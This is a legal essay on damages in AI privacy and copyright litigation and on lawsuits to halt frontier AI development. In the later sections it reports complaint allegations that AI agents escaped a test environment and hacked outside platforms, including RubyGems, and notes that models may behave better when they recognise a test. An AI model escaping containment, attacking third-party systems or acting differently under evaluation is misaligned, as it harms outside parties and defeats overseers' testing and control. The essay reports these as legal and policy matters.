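
In *Rodriguez v. Google LLC* (N.D. Cal. 2026), the court could have avoided putting a price on privacy by taking Google's profits instead, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused to do so for two main reasons.

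Seeborg first held that the users had an adequate alternative. A federal court can order a company to give up profits as a discretionary equitable remedy only if ordinary damages would be inadequate. These users had asked for damages and received less than they wanted, but Seeborg didn't think a disappointing verdict made damages inadequate. He refused to give them "a second bite at the apple." He distinguished an earlier privacy case in which the plaintiffs had explained before trial why damages could not reach the defendant's profits. A class may therefore have to decide early whether to stress what its members lost or what the company gained.

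Seeborg also found the profit estimate unconvincing. Google used the data to show advertisers whether their ads had worked. Suppose an advertiser spends $100 and $55 of it leads people to download an app. The users' expert attributed the $55 in revenue to this kind of tracking, but the advertiser had spent the money before anyone measured the result. Seeborg wanted to compare what advertisers spent with what they would have spent without the data. The difference might have been small, since a Google witness testified that about 80 percent of advertisers also used an outside service to check their ads.

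That is the right comparison, but it puts users at a disadvantage because Google is much better placed to make it. The comparison would be even harder to make for training data. Meta forecast that generative AI would bring it between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. Removing one novel from the training data would probably have no detectable effect on that amount, while removing every copyrighted book might change it a lot. The books could therefore be valuable together even though no author could prove the value of her own contribution.

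The users had relied on the Ninth Circuit's 2020 Facebook decision, which let people seek a share of profits even if they had suffered no loss themselves. Judge Seeborg treated that decision as still valid after *TransUnion*, but said it didn't help people who had tried to prove damages and largely failed.

### What fixed sums do at scale

Statutory damages avoid most of these problems because Congress or a state legislature has already set the price. A copyright owner who registered in time can choose statutory damages, and the jury then awards between $750 and $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Statutory damages for removing copyright management information (CMI) are $2,500 to $25,000 per violation.

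Suppose a developer copies 100,000 registered works and strips the CMI from each one once:

| Claim | At the minimum | At the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | $75 million | $3 billion |
| Willful infringement | $75 million | $15 billion |
| Removal of CMI | $250 million | $2.5 billion |

The minimum statutory damages for removing an article's byline are more than three times the minimum for copying the article. This gives news sites such as Raw Story another reason to sue over the removal of copyright management information (CMI), which includes bylines.

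Total damages depend heavily on what the law counts as a separate violation. Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans. It sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that White Castle, a hamburger chain, could violate the law again each time an employee scanned a finger to use a work computer. The company estimated that it might owe as many as 9,500 workers more than $17 billion, or about $1.8 million each.

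The legislature changed the rule in August 2024. A person can now recover only once from a company that repeatedly collects their fingerprint or face in the same way. A negligent employer whose 100,000 workers each scan a finger 500 times a year would have faced up to $50 billion in damages under the old rule, compared with $100 million under the new one. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million, close to $1,000 per worker. The new rule avoids the absurd totals of the old one, but it gives a company little reason to stop after the first scan.

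### Settlement pressure and the constitutional limit

Fixed sums also make it easier to certify a class, as an article on the legal site JD Supra points out, and the large totals add to the pressure to settle. If the developer with 100,000 works thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing $3 billion, its expected loss is $300 million. Settling for $200 million would be sensible even though it expects to win. If the worst outcome is a $15 billion award that would bankrupt it, it may pay much more. Anthropic's settlement with authors came to about $3,000 a book, four times the statutory minimum and 2 percent of the maximum.

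The Constitution puts some limit on total statutory damages. ViSalus, a multi-level marketing company, made about 1.85 million illegal telemarketing calls. Federal law sets damages of at least $500 per call, so the trial court ordered the company to pay $925 million. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that a total can violate due process "in certain extreme circumstances" even when the amount per violation is constitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service.

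The *Wakefield* court built on a 1919 Supreme Court case, according to JD Supra. A railroad had overcharged two sisters 66 cents each, and the justices upheld awards of $75, more than 100 times the loss. They said an award would be unconstitutional only if it was so severe that it was wholly out of proportion to the offense. The *Wakefield* court applied that test to the total as well as to the individual award.

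The Ninth Circuit told the trial court to decide whether the $925 million was excessive and, if so, how far to reduce it, but didn't say how much was too much. *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue* (Klotz, 2024) reports that a later ruling in the case avoided the question. The limit therefore gives defendants only modest protection, because they would have to risk a trial, lose, and then hope for an unpredictable reduction.

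Suppose a statute awarded $500 to each of the 10 million users who lost $3. The company would owe $5 billion for $30 million of harm, or 167 times as much. That looks disproportionate, though a court should also consider how often companies get away with such violations. If only one violation in ten leads to a successful lawsuit, awarding ten times the loss makes a company pay, on average, for all the harm it causes. That could justify an award of $300 million in this example, but hardly $5 billion.

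### Harm from a flood of AI text

Authors may lose readers to AI-written books that copy none of their sentences. Someone who wants a spy novel might buy a cheap one generated in an afternoon instead of one by a human author. Judge Chhabria called this harm market dilution and thought it was the best argument the authors suing Meta could have made.

Dilution matters first in deciding whether the copying is fair use and therefore legal. The most important of the four fair use factors is the effect on the market for the original, and a judge must also consider what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did. Judge Chhabria reasoned that a single similar book does an author little harm, but a language model can help people produce millions. He expected the effect to vary, since AI-written books might not hurt Agatha Christie's sales but could keep the next Agatha Christie from being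 noticed.

Only harm caused by copying counts. Suppose a romance novelist would sell 10,000 copies a year without AI, 9,000 if developers trained only on books whose copyright had expired, and 7,000 if they also trained on recent novels. The relevant loss is 2,000 copies a year, not 3,000. If developers left out only her books, she would probably still sell about 7,000, because the models would have learned from thousands of other romances.

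That makes it very hard for her to prove her own damages, but she can still use the dilution theory to argue against fair use, because there the judge can consider the combined effect of all such copying. If she wins on fair use and registered her books in time, she can choose statutory damages without having to put a price on the 2,000 copies. Dilution is therefore more useful for showing that a developer broke the law than for calculating what it owes.

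### Why the theory failed against Meta

The authors never mentioned dilution in their complaint or their own motion for summary judgment. They relied mainly on lost license fees and on Llama's ability to repeat their text, though neither side's expert got it to produce more than 50 words from any of their books.

Meta's expert reported that the release of Llama 3 had no noticeable effect on sales of the authors' books. The authors answered with part of an expert's report that mentioned articles about AI-generated books on Amazon. They had no evidence on the questions Chhabria wanted answered: whether Llama could write such books, whether those books competed with the authors' own, how many sales they took, and how much worse the competition was because Meta had trained on copyrighted work.

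Meta had to prove fair use because it is a defense. But Meta had offered some evidence that its copying did no harm and the authors had offered none that it did, so Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025. He admitted that this result "may be in significant tension with reality." Meta's evidence was fairly weak because it covered only a short period after one release. The authors could have commissioned a much better test, such as a study of sales by genre before and after AI-written books became common.

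Judge Alsup had rejected the same kind of argument two days earlier in the case against Anthropic. He compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also produces competing books and which copyright law doesn't forbid. Chhabria called the analogy "inapt" because one person with a model can generate countless books in very little time. Chhabria is right that scale increases the harm. Alsup's stronger point is that copyright has never protected authors from new competitors as such. Chhabria answered that these competitors are better because a company copied the authors' expression without paying.

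The US Copyright Office had also accepted a form of the theory in a pre-publication report in May 2025. Plaintiffs are now relying on dilution in the suits against OpenAI before Judge Stein. Authors Alliance, a group that favors broad fair use, filed a brief against them. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, says that 55 others have filed or joined briefs, and argues that a rule made for AI won't stay confined to AI. The worry is reasonable, because authors depend on fair use too. A court could limit the rule to copying that produces competitors on a very large scale, but it would then have to define that scale.

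The Ninth Circuit hasn't reviewed Chhabria's ruling. In June 2026 the authors asked permission to appeal before their case ended, but only over Meta's downloading of pirated books, not his dilution ruling, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026). Chhabria refused in July. He called the downloading question difficult and said that Alsup "makes a good point" about it, but he expected a final judgment soon in at least one of his cases against Meta, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors’ motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (2026). An appeal from that judgment could cover all these issues.

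The authors' remaining claims concern whether Meta shared pirated books with other people while downloading them. Expert discovery on those claims was due to close on November 20, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*.

### Did the $425 million verdict deter Google?

Seeborg awarded the users' lawyers $146.8 million, about a third of the money, according to Law360's *'Exemplary Performance' Earns Google Users' Attys $146.8M*. That leaves roughly $2.85 for each of the 98 million users, before other costs and any interest. Google filed a notice of appeal on September 21, 2026, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026), so nobody is likely to be paid soon.

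Deterrence depends on how the total compares with what Google gained. Seeborg thought the jury had probably concluded that Google made less than $425 million from the data. If that conclusion was right, the verdict took away the whole profit. If the users' estimate of $2.36 billion was right, Google kept more than $1.9 billion. A lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said it would take "a lot more than $425 million" for Google to change completely, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Trial Loss Shows Distaste of Complicated Privacy Terms*.

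Google made one change, which was to state on its account page that it can collect data not associated with users' accounts whatever settings they choose. The users had asked for an order requiring Google to stop the collection, delete the old data and destroy any models built with it. Seeborg refused, partly because the violation was misleading people about the collection, not the collection itself. He also thought the damages had already compensated users for Google's continued use of the old data. The verdict encourages companies to describe their tracking accurately much more than it encourages them to reduce it.

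### A settlement that pays class members nothing

A second group of users complained that Google had stored their locations after they turned off a setting called Location History. Google settled for $62 million. The class contained an estimated 247.7 million people, about three quarters of the US population, so an equal split would have given each person 25 cents before fees.

None of the class members will receive any money. The lawyers got $18.6 million, and 21 organizations that work on internet privacy will share $42.64 million, or about 17 cents per class member. Lawyers call this *cy pres*, from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible". When a court can't sensibly have the money paid to the victims, it directs the money to a group whose work should benefit them. Google also agreed to correct the conduct the users had complained about.

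The Ninth Circuit voted 2–1 on August 26, 2026, to uphold the settlement in *In re Google Location History Litigation*. Clifton (2026) wrote for the majority that the individual shares were too small to distribute. Google had evidence that it couldn't identify the class members, because one person may have several accounts and several people may share one. The three objectors suggested letting users file claims. They expected 1.5 percent to file, which would give each up to $17, but Clifton replied that the other 98.5 percent would get nothing.

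Judge Danielle Forrest argued in dissent that the court should at least have tried to pay the class. Users might remember whether they had turned the setting off and could say so in a sworn statement. The trial court had estimates of what it would cost to process their claims, and these can be set against the $42.64 million:

| Share of class filing claims | Cost of processing | Left for each claimant |
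|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.9 million | about $16.40 |
| 3% | $4 million | about $5.20 |
| 7% | $8.2 million | about $2.00 |

These figures support Forrest on cost, since more than 80 percent of the money would reach claimants even at the highest rate. Verifying claims is the harder problem, because few people can remember a phone setting from years ago, and a $16 payment might attract claims from many who never changed it.

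Who receives the money makes little direct difference to deterrence, because Google pays $62 million either way. When victims are hard to find, paying charities is much better than letting the company keep the money. Otherwise, a company could reduce its liability by spreading a harm more thinly.

The indirect effects are more worrying. People who will receive nothing have little reason to check whether their lawyers bargained hard. Forrest also warned that a defendant may have ties to the organizations it pays. Such a payment may cost the company less than it appears to. In an earlier Facebook settlement, for example, the money went to a new charity run partly by a Facebook executive.

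The amount also looks low beside the later verdict. At the verdict's rate of $4.34 per person, 247.7 million people would have received almost $1.1 billion, about 17 times the settlement. The two cases involved different data, and a settlement should be lower to reflect the chance of losing at trial. But the difference in risk seems unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Another settlement paid the class no cash. In March 2026 a judge approved a deal that gives 169 million Google users a way to keep their personal data out of auctions for targeted ads. The users' lawyers valued it at between $1.4 billion and $21.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Real Time Ad Bidding Settlement Gets Final Court Nod* (2026). That is about $8 to $128 per person. An opt-out tool can do more for users than a payment of 25 cents, but only if they use it, and its value to the class is a poor guide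 to what it costs Google.

### The Clearview settlement

Clearview AI copied billions of photos from the web and built a facial recognition service that it sells mainly to police. People brought a class action under the Illinois biometric privacy law and other state laws. Clearview couldn't afford the damages it might have owed, so it offered the class part of the company instead. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gives the class a 23 percent stake, worth about $51.75 million at the company's January 2024 valuation of $225 million.

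The class will get cash for its stake in Clearview if the company goes public or is sold. A court-appointed representative can also sell the stake, or instead demand 17 percent of Clearview's revenue for a limited period. Nobody has a reliable count of the Americans whose faces are in the database. If there are 100 million, the stake is worth about 52 cents per person before fees, or about $207 per claimant if only 250,000 of them file claims.

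The arrangement has an advantage over a large judgment that Clearview could never pay, because the owners give up nearly a quarter of the company's value and the class shares in any growth. A startup therefore can't use its lack of cash as a reason to offer its victims almost nothing.

Clearview's settlement gives the people who objected to its business a financial interest in its success, since they will get more if it sells more face searches and very little if it fails. Attorneys general from 22 states and Washington, D.C., opposed the settlement, partly because it placed no new restrictions on what Clearview could do with their residents' faces. An earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union barred Clearview from selling its database to most private companies, but Clearview can still sell it to the police in most of the country.

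## Can anyone sue to stop a dangerous AI system before it causes harm?

Four nonprofit groups sued five AI companies in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, seeking an injunction rather than damages to stop the companies from building more capable models. American judges rarely grant injunctions against harm that may never occur.

### Why most claims have to wait for an injury

A plaintiff who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant's carelessness injured her. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) gives the example of someone who drives carelessly all day without hitting anyone. He hasn't violated anybody's rights, so nobody can sue him. Product liability also requires an injury. Buyers can sometimes recover the extra money they paid for a defective product, but a bystander who never bought it can't.

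An injunction is the only private remedy that can prevent the harm itself, since even medical monitoring comes after an exposure.

Courts seldom issue injunctions against carelessness, and Johnson offers several reasons. In a typical injunction case, the facts are clear and the law is in dispute. Homeowners who sue an airport over longer hours know there will be more noise, and the judge decides whether they have a right to quiet. When the danger is uncertain, the judge has to predict whether anyone will be injured. People also rarely know in advance who will injure them. If they do know, the police or a regulator can usually deal with the danger, as with a drunk neighbor who fires guns in his yard.

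That last reason is weaker for AI. The companies that build the most capable models are well known, and the Trump administration has so far declined to regulate them on a large scale, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

Courts occasionally stop a dangerous activity before anyone gets hurt. In *Harris Stanley Coal v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (1946), a railroad in Kentucky wanted to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine, because the mountain might slide onto the tracks. The trial judge refused, partly because a landslide would kill people only if a train was passing at the time. The Sixth Circuit reversed, writing that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds," even though it accepted that a disaster was unlikely.

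The decision makes more sense as one about a specific danger. Read literally, that sentence would also shut down the railroad, since trains carry some risk of killing people too. Experts had testified about a particular mountain above a particular track, and the railroad was asking the court to stop a particular kind of mining.

### What a plaintiff has to show

In 1976 Los Angeles police stopped Adolph Lyons over a burned-out taillight. He said that an officer choked him until he passed out, although he had not resisted. He sued for damages and for an order restricting chokeholds. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that he couldn't seek the order, because he had not shown a "real and immediate threat" that the police would choke him again. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that nobody could ever show this, so nobody could challenge the practice,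 even though at least 16 people had died after police chokeholds. Under the same rule, people injured by an AI system can seek damages for that injury, but to seek an order restricting the system they need evidence that it will probably injure them again.

A second rule bars "generalized grievances," which are complaints that a plaintiff shares with every other citizen, such as a wish that the government would obey the law. This rule probably doesn't bar a suit over human extinction, even though extinction would harm everyone equally. The Supreme Court said in *Spokeo* that many people can share a concrete injury, and it warned in 1973 that the most widespread harms could otherwise be "questioned by nobody." Death is plainly a concrete injury, but it would be difficult to show that it is likely enough.

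Many feared AI disasters also depend on a criminal, such as a terrorist who asks a model for help with a pathogen. In *Clapper*, the justices were reluctant to guess what independent people would do, but in a 2019 case about the census they accepted that plaintiffs can rely on other people's predictable reactions. Some of a chatbot's users will predictably attempt fraud, but it is much harder to predict that one will build a weapon and use it on the plaintiff's city.

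This problem doesn't arise when the AI system does the damage without a human telling it to. The nonprofits' *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Platkin LLP, 2026) alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform. A victim of such an attack can trace the harm directly to the developer.

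Finally, the plaintiff has to propose an order that a judge can supervise. A federal injunction must describe in reasonable detail what the defendant may not do, so "build models safely" is too vague, while "disconnect these agents from the internet" is probably clear enough. The plaintiff must also show a likely injury that money can't repair. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the possibility of such an injury isn't enough for a preliminary injunction, which is an order that lasts until the trial ends.

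### The lawsuit against the Large Hadron Collider

The closest precedent for a small chance of an enormous catastrophe is a lawsuit over the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometer ring under the French-Swiss border in which the European laboratory CERN smashes particles together. In March 2008, before CERN switched it on, Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish journalist, sued in Hawaii (Zyga 2010, *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*).

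They described three ways the collider might destroy the Earth. It could create a tiny black hole that swallowed the planet, start a reaction that turned all matter into an exotic form called a strangelet, or set off another runaway reaction through a particle called a magnetic monopole. The US government cited a CERN safety review in response, which had found "no basis for any concerns."

No law set safety standards for particle accelerators, so the plaintiffs relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action" before taking it. As Johnson points out, even a victory would only have paused the project until the government finished its study.

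In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed a suit over CERN's collider because the U.S. role was too small to make the project a major federal action. The United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9 percent, and earlier courts had held that 10 percent was too little. It had helped build 38 of roughly 1,890 magnets and had no vote on CERN's council. Gillmor therefore didn't need to decide whether the plaintiffs had standing. She acknowledged that scientists disagreed and that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists," but said it belonged in the political process.

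By the time the appeal failed in August 2010, the collider had reached half of its full energy. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) held that Wagner lacked standing for three reasons:

- He had alleged only "potential adverse consequences," and an injury requires a credible threat of harm.
- The American government's failure to write an environmental report would not be what destroyed the Earth.
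- CERN controlled the collider and was not a party to the case, so an order against the US government would change nothing.

The last two reasons applied because Wagner and Sancho never properly served CERN with the complaint and because treaties protect it from lawsuits in France and Switzerland. Someone who sues OpenAI or Anthropic in California doesn't have these problems, because the company builds the system, controls it and has to obey the court. The ruling is also unpublished and doesn't bind later judges, so it is a weaker precedent against AI suits than it first appears.

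The requirement of a credible threat does carry over, and it can defeat plaintiffs who fear something much more ordinary than a black hole. In June 2026, in *Clean Air Council, et al. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, et al* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed a suit by environmental groups over refineries that use hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic chemical. The judge found that the groups had not alleged a credible threat that "a probabilistic harm will materialize," but let them try again. Hydrogen fluoride is known to be lethal, so the ruling shows that a well-understood hazard isn't enough without evidence that an accident is likely to reach the plaintiffs.

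### How should a judge weigh a tiny chance of an enormous loss?

Johnson asked what a judge should do if a case like *Sancho* got past these preliminary issues. Some courts grant a preliminary injunction if the plaintiff raises "serious questions" and the hardships tip "sharply" in her favor. Delaying the collider would have idled thousands of people and held back physics for years, but destroying the planet would be worse, so the hardships clearly favored the plaintiffs. The judge would then have to decide, perhaps within ten days, whether the physics raised a serious question, although even many physicists couldn't follow the most important paper.

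Multiplying the probability by the loss doesn't help much, because the result depends almost entirely on the probability, which experts disagree about. If an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing 8 billion people, the expected loss is 8 lives. If the chance is one in a million, it is 8,000. The loss is also so large that even a very implausible story about extinction could justify an injunction. *Winter* guards against this in federal court by requiring a likely injury, but it also seems to exclude a well-supported 1 percent chance of extinction, which it would be unreasonable to ignore.

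Expert witnesses are hard to evaluate because, as Johnson puts it, they are afraid either for their livelihoods or for their lives. In the case of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN said that half of the world's particle physicists came there for their research. The usual legal test of scientific evidence, which considers whether an expert's theory is testable, also fails, because testing the theory in this case meant turning on the collider. Even years of safe operation wouldn't strictly prove that the next collision was safe.

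Johnson therefore suggests that judges examine how the experts reached their conclusion. He lists four sources of error: a defective theory, faulty scientific work, credulity or neglect, and bias or outside influence.

A simple calculation supports this approach. Suppose a safety report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. The judge thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report's reasoning is wrong, and that the risk would then be 1 in 10,000:

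overall risk ≈ 1/1,000,000,000 + (1/1,000 × 1/10,000) ≈ 1 in 10 million

That is about 100 times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong. Judges have some experience assessing whether a report is reliable. They can ask who paid for it, whether outsiders could check it, and whether the organization's earlier assurances proved true. They still have to guess how dangerous the activity would be if the report were wrong, so this method makes the problem more manageable but doesn't solve it.

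A judge should find AI cases somewhat easier to evaluate than the collider case. According to Hetzscholdt's *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026), independent researchers examined parts of the July incident. A judge could also appoint a neutral expert. An AI system can fail in small ways before it fails catastrophically, whereas a collider that has made only harmless particles provides little evidence about the risk of black holes. Small failures show whether a company's safeguards work as it said they would, though they don't reveal the probability of a large failure.

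### What the climate cases show

Climate change is another harm that nearly everyone shares and that will mostly happen in the future. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), several states wanted the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Massachusetts could sue, because rising seas were already taking land it owned. The majority wrote that "the risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real." Massachusetts could sue even though the rest of the world was also losing land and regulating American cars would solve only a small part of the problem.

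That sentence is the best support in Supreme Court precedent for a suit over the risk of AI catastrophe, but Massachusetts had advantages that most AI plaintiffs lack. It was already losing coastline, the justices gave it special treatment as a state, and Congress had passed a law that let it challenge the agency's decision. It also didn't ask the Court to stop the driving that contributed to the harm.

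In *Juliana v. United States*, twenty-one young people sued to make the federal government prepare a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit accepted that climate change was injuring some of them and that federal policy had contributed to it, but ruled against them 2–1, reasoning that no judge could design or supervise such a plan.

In a later, narrower case, twenty-two young people challenged three of President Trump's executive orders, according to ELR's *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026), and the Ninth Circuit ruled against them on June 2, 2026. It held that their injuries were too speculative to trace to the orders and that the relief they wanted was still beyond a court's power, according to Law360's *9th Circuit Affirms Lack Of Standing In Youths’ Climate Change Suit* (2026). A judge can't supervise the remedy when plaintiffs challenge a whole energy system, but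 plaintiffs who challenge one policy can't show how much of the warming it causes.

In *Held v. Montana*, sixteen young people challenged a state law that forbade officials to consider greenhouse gases when reviewing new projects. The Montana Supreme Court struck the law down in December 2024, relying on the state constitution's promise of a "clean and healthful environment." Striking down the law didn't require the judges to supervise anything, but it didn't close any coal mines either. No state constitution has an obvious equivalent for AI, and the plaintiffs sued a government, not a company.

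### The strongest claim a private plaintiff could bring

A private plaintiff would have the best chance if an AI system had already harmed her without help from a criminal and was likely to do so again. The operator of a website that AI agents keep attacking might qualify. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that the incidents in Florida's case against OpenAI include an attack on RubyGems, a service where programmers share code.

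Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a day and reports that one in ten million leads to an attack on an outside computer system. That is about 36 attacks a year. If the agents choose targets randomly among a million websites, each site has a yearly chance of about 1 in 27,000, and none of the owners has standing. But if, according to the developer's logs, a third of the attacks hit code-sharing services, and there are only ten such services, each can expect about 1.2 attacks a year and has about a 70 percent chance of at least one. A service that has already been attacked twice could make a good case that the threat is real and immediate.

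The service would still need a valid claim. The federal hacking law lets victims seek an injunction, but the access must be intentional. The developer could say it never intended its agents to attack anyone, though that defense gets weaker each time it runs the same agents after learning what they do. The service could also sue for interference with its computers if the attacks slowed or damaged them.

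If the plaintiff won, the remedy might do little for anyone else, because the judge could order the developer only to block its agents from the plaintiff's website. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally can't order more than the plaintiffs need for complete relief. The developer would have to contain its agents completely only if nothing less would protect this plaintiff.

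Someone in Chicago who fears that a terrorist will use the same company's model to make a biological weapon would have a weaker case. She is in no more danger than millions of other people, the attack depends on an unidentified criminal, and nothing like it has happened to her before. Private plaintiffs therefore have some of their weakest cases against the worst AI risks, but a fairly strong one against a nuisance that a company could fix quickly.

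### What would a company's safety report prove?

AI companies publish test results and warnings about their models, and plaintiffs can generally use a company's own statements against it in court. A report that describes a hazard is strong evidence that the company knew about it. In the example above, the report also gives the rate of attacks.

Reports are weaker evidence of what will happen to a particular person. Testers often try hard to make a model misbehave, so misbehavior rates may be much higher in tests than in ordinary use. They may also be lower, if the model behaves better when it recognizes a test. When a company writes that it "cannot rule out" that a model would help someone make a weapon, it is admitting uncertainty, which may not be enough for a judge looking for a likely injury.

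Executives' predictions have a similar problem. The nonprofits' complaint quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. That is higher than many risks that have supported standing, but he was talking about AI in general, including what other companies and governments might do with it. A judge needs to know how much of that risk comes from the defendants' next models and how much of it an injunction would remove.

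The complaint also cites Anthropic's November 2026 filing for its stock market listing, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies list nearly every conceivable danger in these filings to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that such an incident is likely. It is better evidence that damages would be an inadequate remedy, because a court can't order compensation that nobody could pay.

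### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as the right to clean water or safe roads. A public nuisance claim suits widely shared dangers better than a negligence claim does, and the usual remedy is a court order to end the nuisance. But governments bring most of these cases. A private person generally has to show a special injury that differs from everyone else's, which is hard when the harm is widely shared.

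Courts have occasionally ended a nuisance before it hurt anybody. The village of Wilsonville, Illinois, sued the owner of a hazardous waste landfill above an abandoned coal mine that could collapse and release the chemicals. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste. The majority thought harm was highly probable. Justice Howard Ryan would have required a lower probability when the possible harm is more severe. His rule is the most sensible one for AI, but it appeared only in a concurring opinion, and judges would still need some minimum probability to screen out far-fetched claims.

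Judges also disagree about whether a company can create a nuisance by selling a product. A California appeals court ruled in 2017 that it can, and made paint companies pay to clean up lead paint they had promoted while knowing it was dangerous. Oklahoma's highest court rejected the idea in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson.

In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a federal nuisance suit that would have capped power companies' carbon emissions, because Congress had given that job to the Environmental Protection Agency. AI companies can't yet point to a similar federal law, but they can still use the Court's other argument, that a specialist agency is better equipped than a judge to decide how much of a useful but dangerous activity to allow. A New York court had the same worry in 1892, when it refused to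 stop a builder from blasting rock near a damaged house, saying that treating blasting as inherently unlawful would "put an end to all public improvements."

### The suits to halt AI development

Florida, which had sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, made the first of the recent requests. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later the state asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Its lawyers argued that OpenAI's leaders had publicly endorsed such limits and asked the government to impose them.

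As OpenAI's spokesman pointed out in response, supporting a rule for the whole industry isn't the same as agreeing to stop alone. He added that OpenAI had stopped training its strongest models for the time being and wanted more safeguards in place before it restarted. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal.

In October eight more states sued OpenAI. Claims Journal reports that the states want financial penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. A judge would have trouble enforcing that condition, since researchers have no agreed test for alignment.

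The nonprofits' suit in November is the broadest. According to Hetzscholdt, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want to bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on November 12, 2026. The nonprofits also want to stop AI systems from autonomously researching more capable AI.

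Nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs seek an injunction against unlawful or unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint names five such practices, including building superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control, and argues that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

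Suing in state court helps the advocacy groups with standing. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). In the 2024 abortion drug case, the US Supreme Court held that an organization can't create standing by spending money to oppose something. California's standard is easier to meet. Its law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property, but the state's highest court held in 2023 that a doctors' association met this requirement when its staff spent time responding to an insurer's policy.

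The nonprofits will probably find the remedy harder to justify. California appeals courts have told judges to stay out of unfair competition cases that would require them to set complex economic policy, and a freeze on frontier AI would clearly require that. "More capable" is also hard to define, because a new model might be better at medicine and worse at hacking. A freeze would leave Chinese developers free to continue, although under the reasoning in *Massachusetts v. EPA* a partial reduction in risk can be enough. A narrower order, such as one keeping agents off the open internet until an independent tester had checked their containment, would address the incidents in the complaint and be much easier to supervise.

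No defendant had responded and no judge had ruled by November 13, according to Bot Mutiny. It also noted a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

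## Who can act when private plaintiffs in US federal court cannot?

Article III doesn't bind state courts, so a plaintiff who lacks standing in federal court can sometimes bring the same claim in state court. State attorneys general have even more freedom because they don't need an injured plaintiff. Courts outside the United States have ruled separately on whether fear of a future harm deserves compensation.

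### Sending a case back to state court

A company sued in state court can often move the case to federal court. If the plaintiff has no standing there, the federal judge generally has to send the case back instead of dismissing it.

A company that wants to keep a case in federal court may have to argue that it injured the plaintiff. SP Plus ran the parking lots at Dayton's airport, and two customers sued it in an Illinois state court because their receipts showed their cards' expiration dates, which federal law forbids. SP Plus moved the case to federal court and a week later argued that the customers had no concrete injury. In *Collier v. SP Plus* (2018), the Seventh Circuit agreed that they had alleged none. But it held that whoever wants a case in federal court has to show that it belongs there, and it ordered the case back to Illinois state court.

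State courts can hear claims under state privacy and consumer laws, and even federal credit reporting claims like those in *TransUnion*, but they can't hear copyright suits.

### Limits that states set themselves

Some states let people sue over a legal violation even if it caused them no further harm. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), an amusement park had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass without the consent that Illinois's biometric privacy law requires. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the violation alone entitled him to sue.

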